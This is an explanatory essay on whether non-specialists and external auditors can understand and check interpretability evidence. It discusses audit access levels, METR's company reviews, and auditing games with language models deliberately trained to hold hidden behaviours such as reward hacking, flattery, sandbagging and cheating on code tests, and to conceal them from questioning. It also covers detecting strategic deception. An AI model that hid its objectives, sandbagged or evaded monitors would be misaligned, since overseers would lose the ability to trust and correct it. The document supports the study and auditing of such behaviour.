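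The results don't fit well into the benchmark's three levels. Barman and colleagues assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions. A new puzzle is a kind of what-if question, and the grandmasters got better at those. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what two of their examples of the same concept have in common. The players apparently learned to apply something that nobody had put into words.

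The grandmasters were outsiders to neural networks but among the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could move beyond it, and they suggest that other learners may need other teaching methods. They taught the grandmasters chess, not how AlphaZero's network works. The study therefore suggests that experts in a subject can learn from a network without learning the vocabulary of circuits. It leaves open whether someone with no expertise in the subject or in neural networks could do the same.

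### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters managed without words because chess players are used to learning from examples. In most other subjects, people need to talk about what they have found. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that we should coin new words to name machine concepts for people and human concepts for machines.

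Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar label can mislead people when it seems to fit well. OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". People may assume from the name that the neuron responds to sentiment as they understand it, whereas a new word would remind them that the overlap is only partial. Hewitt and colleagues also think that successful words have a useful level of detail, because people stop using words that are too specific or too vague. They doubt that the components found by mechanistic interpretability will meet this standard, since nobody selects those components with a human learner in mind.

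Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They demonstrated it with Gemma, a family of open models from Google:

- **Length.** When they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, the unmodified model never complied on the instructions they tested. It complied much more often when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request.
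- **Diversity.** The model had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within ten tries 69% of the time, because the chance of missing ten times is (8/9)¹⁰, or 0.31. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries succeeded only about 20% of the time. A new word for varied answers made success much more likely.

People can use both words to teach the model something they already understand. This gives them better control over the model but no insight into its concepts. A third, smaller demonstration tested teaching in the other direction, from the model to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to stand for whatever it scored highly. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" answers. One of the "not good" answers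 was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. A person can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, although reading its scores directly would have shown the same thing.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues got stronger results in a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, in a small version of Gemma 3. They then measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the words covered 92% of the distance, but the word for long answers covered only 36%.

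Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new words meant. Its training had included no definitions of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word. Summaries that another AI system compiled from the model's descriptions covered 83% of the distance on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

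Some synonyms worked even though they made no sense to people. For a word that meant "answer in one sentence", the model suggested "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore pass the researchers' check, which tested descriptions on models, and still be meaningless or misleading to a human reader. An equivalent test for people would measure whether readers can predict the model's behavior from a description.

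Some critics say that ordinary language is enough, because one can always describe a new concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but compare it to talking about buildings without the word "house". Their reply shows that a new word saves effort, but not that anyone needs it to understand the concept. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean that we understand it. For example, "induction head" is a successful new term for something inside a machine, but it helps only people who have learned what it stands for.

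### Concepts that nobody can grasp

Teaching and new words can help only if people can learn the concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, meaning networks that handle unfamiliar cases well. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if this conjecture is false.

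Chess gives some reason for concern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But the drop shows only that familiar concepts become harder to detect. The deeper layers may use new concepts that a person could learn, as the grandmasters seem to have done, or may store the old ones in a form that the detection method misses.

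If some concepts are beyond human understanding, neither specialists nor outsiders can grasp them. Concepts that take years of training to learn are the harder cases for outsiders. Explanatory Optimism leaves open how many humans must be able to understand an algorithm and how long it may take them, so it could be true even if only a few hundred specialists understand the algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do consider differences between audiences elsewhere in their paper, arguing that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and how the person wants to use the explanation. Someone who needs a guarantee that a critical system is safe requires more precision than someone who wants to make a rough adjustment. They recommend more research on what makes explanations accessible to different kinds of people, and see a role for the social sciences and human-computer interaction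 research. On this view, an explanation written for circuit researchers isn't necessarily the best one for a doctor, even if the doctor has time to learn the terms.

### The missing user studies

Few if any published studies have given circuit diagrams or labelled features to people untrained in the field and measured what they could then do. The grandmasters saw chess positions rather than circuits, and the research on new words tested only language models as readers. Claims about whether the public can understand circuit explanations therefore rest mostly on impressions.

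A suitable experiment would not be hard to design. Volunteers would predict a model's answers to a set of prompts, study some material, and then predict its answers to new prompts. One group would study a circuit explanation. Another would spend the same time reading examples of the model's answers, since people can learn a lot about a system by watching it. If both groups improved equally, the circuit explanation would have been no more useful for prediction than the examples. A third group could read a convincing but false explanation. If its members felt as confident as the first group, that would confirm that feeling one understands a circuit is a poor guide to whether one does.

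The default circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku would make good material for such an experiment. An outsider can learn in a minute that the model has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless a name seems familiar. They might then predict that the model is more likely to invent facts about a slightly famous scientist than about a complete unknown. This what-if inference goes against the natural expectation that a model makes more things up the less it knows, and it requires no knowledge of queries, keys or residual streams. The experiment could test whether people draw this conclusion.

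### A weaker form of expertise or a different skill

De Jong and De Haro argue that there are different kinds of understanding of a technology, each of which comes in degrees, so the public's understanding need not be a "light" version of what experts have. To discuss how a technology will affect society, people mainly need to grasp what it can do and which purposes it suits, and often don't need to know its inner workings. De Jong and De Haro admit that someone without technical knowledge may overlook risks that are visible only at that level, but they point out that many people will never acquire such knowledge, and that limiting the debate to those who have it would exclude most of the public.

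The two views predict different test results. If outsiders have only a weaker form of the experts' understanding, experts should do at least as well on every question, but if outsiders have a different skill, some of them should beat the experts on some questions. For example, a doctor who has never heard of attention heads may predict better than a circuit researcher what happens when hospital staff start to rely on a model's summaries. In the chess study, the grandmasters could judge AlphaZero's plans in a way that few machine learning researchers could.

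But those questions are about medicine and chess. Outsiders seem unlikely to know anything that specialists don't about the circuit itself, such as what happens when someone removes a head. The "light" view seems right for questions of this kind, and calling an outsider's partial knowledge a different skill would only hide what is missing. An outsider who has learned about the default circuit can use the explanation to anticipate invented answers, perhaps as well as a specialist can. But finding out whether the explanation is true requires suppressing the features and checking whether the model's answers change.

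## What do external auditors of AI models see and do?

Auditors need access to a model's activations to suppress a feature and check whether the answer changes. The developer of a closed model such as Claude decides who gets that access. The main published audits of closed models have relied on the model's answers, the developer's documents and interviews with the developer's staff. Researchers have also tested auditing tools on models whose secrets they already knew. In a 2026 comparison on 56 such models, the best ways of questioning a model uncovered more than tools that read or change its activations.

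### Levels of access

The argument over how much auditors should see largely goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper took three levels of access from software testing and added two, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Run test questions and search for inputs that cause bad answers |
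| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, but not to copy its weights | Study circuits and retrain the model to look for dormant abilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | All of the above, and copy the weights |
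| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Examine how the developer built and tested the model, and design better tests |

Developers worry that auditors might leak a model's weights. De facto white-box access reduces that risk because the auditor sends instructions and the developer's computers carry them out. Using this access, an auditor could ablate a head or patch activations without holding a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure research rooms and legal agreements like those that protect confidential information in other audited industries.

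Grey-box access can include some activations, but their table still lists mechanistic interpretability as impossible at that level. An auditor who can read activations without changing them might find features but couldn't run the ablations that show whether the model uses them.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why querying a model isn't enough to audit it. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones will reveal a problem. They can't examine the parts of a product separately to find out, for instance, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

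Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access to the models it tests. According to the paper, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outsiders who tested the leading companies' unreleased or proprietary models could only query them and read a few documents, such as model cards, the short descriptions developers publish with their models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors with this access query the system itself, so the answers they get reflect how it behaves in practice. They can keep devising new test cases, and they don't need to know anything about the model's inner workings. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' because it leaves open when an auditor needs more than the minimum.

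### A game with a hidden objective

Nobody can measure how well an auditing tool finds hidden behaviour in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore build a hidden behaviour into a model and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores its answers. They also trained the model to conceal this objective when asked about it.

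Four teams of people then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and a single model are too few to show how much any particular tool contributes. The teams also can't repeat the test, because they know the answer. Other researchers at Anthropic later replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary, but the researchers still had only the one model.

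In a second 2025 game, the models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. A third group gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after additional training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. An auditor could repeat this on a company's model only if the company provided both versions.

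### Fifty-six models that won't confess

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, built a larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, and a third praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

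The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour. One method had them imitate answers that didn't disclose it, and the other also penalised answers that did. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

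The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's general instructions, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This standard is generous, since the agent could succeed even if nine of its guesses were wrong. The agent examined every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

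Five of the 12 additional tools used the model's activations:

- A sparse autoencoder, the tool that splits activations into labelled features, listed the strongest features at each position.
- The logit lens applied the model's final scoring step to a middle layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.
- An activation oracle, a second model trained for this purpose, described the activations in plain language.
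- Two steering tools added a direction to the activations at one layer. One direction came from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from the difference between prompts that did and didn't draw out confessions.

The other seven tools needed only control over the model's input and output. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. With user sampling, it had the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. With text completion, it removed the chat format and had the model continue ordinary text. Three further versions of these tools used another AI system to write many varied prompts, run them and return the results. The last tool supplied conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program.

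### Questioning did better on average

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion made almost no difference when the agent wrote its own prompts. When another AI system supplied the prompts, the success rate rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user sampling and 58.0% for text completion. These were the three best tools in the study, and all are black-box, but an auditor restricted to an ordinary chat window couldn't use them.

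The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models:

| Material that taught the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five activation tools, compared with chat | Questioning tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | Text completion with supplied prompts reached 86.6% |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 percentage points | Text completion with supplied prompts reached 82.6% |
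| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 percentage points | No tool gained more than 2.1 percentage points |

Text completion probably did so well in the first two rows because those models had learned their behaviour from documents and may reproduce their content when continuing ordinary text. The last row is a reason for caution about all the tools, because nine of the 12 did worse there than plain chat, and nobody knows which row a future model with a real secret would most resemble.

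Autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, as the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

Autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. On the version trained with documents and imitation, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two questioning tools. This model was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well the autoencoder would work on a new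 model.

The model that favoured Anthropic researchers was harder to audit, and none of the activation tools helped. User sampling with supplied prompts exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to ask how the model treated people from different companies.

### Useful evidence that the agent couldn't use

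Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find the right evidence without improving the agent's success rate. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

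The same happened with plain text. Summaries of recorded conversations explicitly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Agents also neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without supplied prompts, they never used it.

These results therefore measure a tool as used by one particular agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and a human specialist might have got more from the list of features. They also warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because brief additional training tends to leave traces in a small part of a network. All the main results come from one base model, but anyone can check them because the team released the models, training data and agent.

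### What METR does at AI companies

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. The companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to charge for usage.

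Some of METR's work is testing models before release. It published summaries of such evaluations for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, which also used the reasoning the model writes before it answers. An AI system read this reasoning and found many cases of cheating, and it helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

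METR also tests the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In early 2026, one employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that it and an employee of Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

Third, auditors review what a company says about its own risks. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of reports by Anthropic. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible". In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version, and found that the report presented most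 of the evidence clearly.

METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic's February 2026 report had discussed the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of how Anthropic staff used the company's models. The survey had problems with its sample size and question framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR noted that the report also drew on internal tests and monitoring data that the public couldn't see. METR had received some of this evidence through other projects with Anthropic, but didn't review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

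The summaries on METR's list of updates describe the main methods of its work as testing models, attacking monitoring systems and reviewing evidence from the companies. None of them mentions features, circuits or activations, but they are only a sentence or two long, so the work itself could have used some interpretability.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In METR's most detailed look inside a company so far, a small team examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work on new models from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data for 11 weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores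 for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

All of this is outside-the-box evidence. The team could see how unreleased models had scored, but Lorica notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Test scores and staff interviews are more relevant to a question about the pace of research than circuits would be.

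METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Readers can't check much of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

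METR had negotiated permission to reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, and to freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The assessment therefore includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw it all might remain uncertain.

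Lorica reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot see the reasoning behind that conclusion. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to obtain the full version.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a second-hand summary, adds details about METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

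METR published a related review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day, after reading a private version of the August 2026 report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can compare the two positions, and METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

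### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the US government. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord contained four commitments but no dates.

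The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review the company's compliance with the accord.

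*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and that their internal controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The quoted passages don't require the auditor to have any particular skills, including in interpretability. They also don't specify whether the auditor will have access only to the model's answers or also to its activations and the company's documents and staff. Casper and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that calls for audits often leave the form of access open.

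Stan notes that no date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the audit has not begun. The pledges remain voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the framework into binding regulation.

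## Does an auditor need the specialists' concepts?

When a developer cites circuits as evidence that its model is safe, an external auditor has to decide how much that evidence is worth. A sceptic could argue that no outsider is able to do this:

1. An external audit must judge the developer's evidence independently.
2. Judging evidence about circuits requires understanding the circuit explanation.
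3. Understanding the explanation requires the specialists' conceptual toolkit.
4. Only insiders have that toolkit.
5. Therefore no outsider can audit evidence about circuits.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Ignoring the evidence or trusting the developer

In the comparison of 56 models with hidden behaviours, questioning the model worked better on average than using circuit evidence. But relying on questioning alone is risky if the model might be strategically deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A strategically deceptive model could behave well in every test and badly after release, so many researchers argue that only evidence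 from inside the model could expose it.

The auditor could also take the developer's word. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, rejects the philosopher John Hardwig's view that laypeople always rely on experts blindly. He argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He lists five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests, and their track records. For example, a novice watching a debate may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. An audit could arrange such a debate by hiring a specialist to challenge the developer, although good coaching can also make a speaker seem better informed.

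*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue oneself, or assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman chose the second because novices can't match the experts' training. Auditors with access to the model can do some of both by testing the experts' predictions.

### Checking predictions without following the explanation

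In 2000, only astronomers could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Goldman uses this example to show that novices may be unable to assess a claim when an expert makes it but able to check it easily later. If someone keeps making correct predictions of this kind, novices can infer that the person has expertise, even if they don't know how the predictions were made. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices can get.

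An auditor can check many claims about circuits in the same way. The developer first writes down what will happen when a certain group of features are suppressed. The auditor then chooses prompts the developer hasn't seen, and someone runs the test. The auditor doesn't need to know what a feature is to see that the model has answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A prediction this specific is also hard to get right by luck, unlike a prediction that some score will fall.

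An auditor can also plant known flaws. Suppose the auditor trains ten models, gives five of them a hidden behaviour, and asks the developer's specialists to pick out those five using their tools. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so a random guess has a 0.4% chance of being right.

Smith and colleagues explain why success on planted flaws may not carry over to the cases that matter most. Training a flaw into a model changes its behavior but not necessarily its beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably following a reflex, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A tool could detect such reflexes and still miss planned deception. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training a model on invented documents, but this sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. Training the model to hide the belief also makes it harder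 to check that the model has it.

Anyone with statistical training can spot some errors. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. Even with all its weights replaced by random numbers, parts of its activations still appeared to track whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Similarly, if researchers test 65,000 features for a connection to deception at the usual 5% threshold, about 3,250 will seem to have one even if none does.

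Correcting for the number of tests solves the problem in the BERT example. In harder cases, the effect is larger than chance would produce but no larger than in a random network, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. For classifiers trained on activations, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

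An auditor can therefore refute an explanation without understanding it. But choosing a good test and interpreting a surprising result often require the specialists' concepts. For example, an auditor who removes the previous-token head while holding attention shares fixed may wrongly accuse the developer of inventing the head's role. A specialist would know that this kind of ablation hides that role.

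### Restating the claim in plain words

Goldman notes that novices may be unable to assess a statement because they don't know its vocabulary, or because they understand it but can't tell whether it is true. Plain language removes the first obstacle. For induction heads, a developer could write: "When a word comes up again, this part of the model makes whatever followed it last time more likely. It stops doing so if you remove a certain part of an earlier layer." Auditors can understand both sentences without the toolkit, and they can check whether they are true if they have access to the model.

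The restatement covers only the effects it mentions. A specialist who knows how the heads match and copy can work out other effects, such as what happens when the word has appeared twice before with different continuations. An auditor who has only the two sentences must ask the developer about each new case.

Restating a technical claim in plain language can also change it. "The unit labelled 'deception' was inactive" describes a measurement of one part of an autoencoder. Restating it as "The model was not thinking about deception" turns it into a claim about what the model represents, which could be false even if the measurement is correct. Developers usually write these summaries, and auditors who can't read the technical version can't check that the summary matches it. Somebody on the audit team therefore needs the specialists' concepts, even if the public report doesn't use them.

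The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"*. Companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and machine learning uses so many variables that its operations don't fit the way humans reason. Plain language and training help with the second problem, but they don't reveal what a company has redacted, and the third problem affects specialists too. An auditor who hears that some evidence is "too technical" should ask which kind of opacity the developer means, because hiring a specialist won't help if the obstacle is secrecy.

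### Hiring or training someone with the skills

The claim that only insiders have the toolkit is true by definition if "insiders" means anyone with the skills, but then it shows only that unskilled people can't audit circuit evidence. If the word means the developer's employees, the claim is false, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was written mostly by people who worked elsewhere. An audit organisation can hire such people, although the field is small and many of them may have worked for a developer or hope to.

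An auditor could also train its own staff, who might not need to become circuit researchers. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) use "interactional expertise" to mean fluency in the language practitioners use with each other. They argue that people can acquire it by talking with practitioners, without doing the work, and can then make technical judgements as well as practitioners do. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on this kind of expertise.

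Harry Collins coined the term during fieldwork among gravitational wave physicists. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough, and that the full detectors would gain the remaining sensitivity by being 100 times longer. Collins, who isn't a physicist, asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration that the full detectors would use. It hadn't, and Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish answered "Of course", though he considered such noise a tedious engineering problem rather than a fundamental one. An auditor with similar fluency might ask whether a developer measured a feature under the same instructions, and with the same tools, that the model will have after release.

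This fluency takes years to acquire. Collins had spent nearly a decade in the field before he passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from those of a gravitational wave physicist, and the test excluded mathematical questions. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. One of their checks is whether a person knows which publications specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper supporting his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves. The field ignored it, but an outsider could not have learned that from the paper. Similarly, someone who has only read the 2022 work on induction heads may not know that later experiments have undermined its account of few-shot learning. Collins and Evans suggest that this fluency fades without regular contact with practitioners.

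An auditor with interactional expertise could meet de Regt's criterion for intelligible theories (CIT) without having patched an activation, because people can show in conversation that they foresee a theory's consequences. The auditor would still need someone else to run the tests.

Collins did not think he was entitled to overrule Barish, who had to take responsibility for the detectors. But he thought interactional expertise might count for more if the public were at risk, for instance if gravitational waves could cause cancer. In that case, Collins and Evans would expect physicists to keep their view of the physics but present the uncertainty differently to the people making the decision. Similarly, external auditors can accept a developer's best estimate and still object that it is too uncertain to justify releasing a model.

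### When agreement adds no evidence

The sceptic can respond that auditors who learn the developer's vocabulary may also use the same features, labels and assumptions, and so make the same mistakes, even if they have no financial ties to the developer. Financial independence does still matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

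Goldman shows with probabilities why such an auditor's agreement may be worth nothing. Suppose a developer's method reports "no deception" for 90% of honest models and 30% of deceptive ones. If both kinds are equally likely at first, that report raises the probability that the model is honest from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The effect of an auditor's agreement then depends on how often the auditor would have repeated the developer's mistake:

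| Auditor's method | Agrees if the model is honest | Agrees if it is deceptive | Probability of honesty after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features and labels as the developer | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Same concepts, but catches a third of the developer's errors | 100% | 67% | 82% |
| Unrelated method, equally reliable | 90% | 30% | 90% |

An auditor adds something only if they are less likely to agree with the developer when the developer is wrong. The auditor in the first row adds nothing. An auditor who agreed with the developer 80% of the time would also add nothing if that rate were the same for honest and deceptive models.

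Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle of non-independence is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is an auditor who chose the developer's method after carefully comparing several. That choice is some evidence that the method is good, even if the auditor then follows it blindly. An auditor who uses the method because a training course taught it provides much less evidence.

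An auditor who shares the specialists' concepts can still criticize their work. Goldman allows that someone can start from an expert's reasons and still add evidence by considering objections the expert missed. Yin and Steinhardt used the field's own vocabulary to show that induction heads matter little for few-shot learning in larger models. Other errors are easier to see with concepts from outside the field. The work showing how replacing and restoring a component can give different results relied on a theory from statistics that the field had largely neglected. An audit team therefore has reason to include someone who uses different concepts, as well as someone who doesn't work for the developer.

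### An invented case: the quiet deception feature

Suppose a developer reports that a feature linked to deception in its model stayed inactive throughout 2,000 safety tests. Three auditors examine the claim: one has only the summary, one is a statistician who can run tests on the model, and one is an interpretability specialist with full access.

The reader of the summary can't check the measurement, but can see that the summary doesn't say how often the feature stays inactive during lies. An inactive feature is reassuring only if it would have been active during a lie. Suppose 10% of the answers in some category are lies, and the feature stays inactive during 99% of honest answers. If it also stays inactive during 80% of lies, finding it inactive lowers the probability that an answer is a lie only from 10% to about 8%. If it stays inactive during just 5% of lies, the probability falls to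 about 0.6%. The reader can ask for the missing figure without knowing what a feature is, and can treat the claim as weak if the developer doesn't provide it.

The statistician can estimate the figure. If the feature is active in 10 of 50 known lies, it detects about 20% of lies of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. The statistician can also ask how many features with similar labels the developer examined, since a developer with 100 of them could easily find one that stayed inactive. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that statisticians develop methods for this kind of multiple testing in circuit research. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete.

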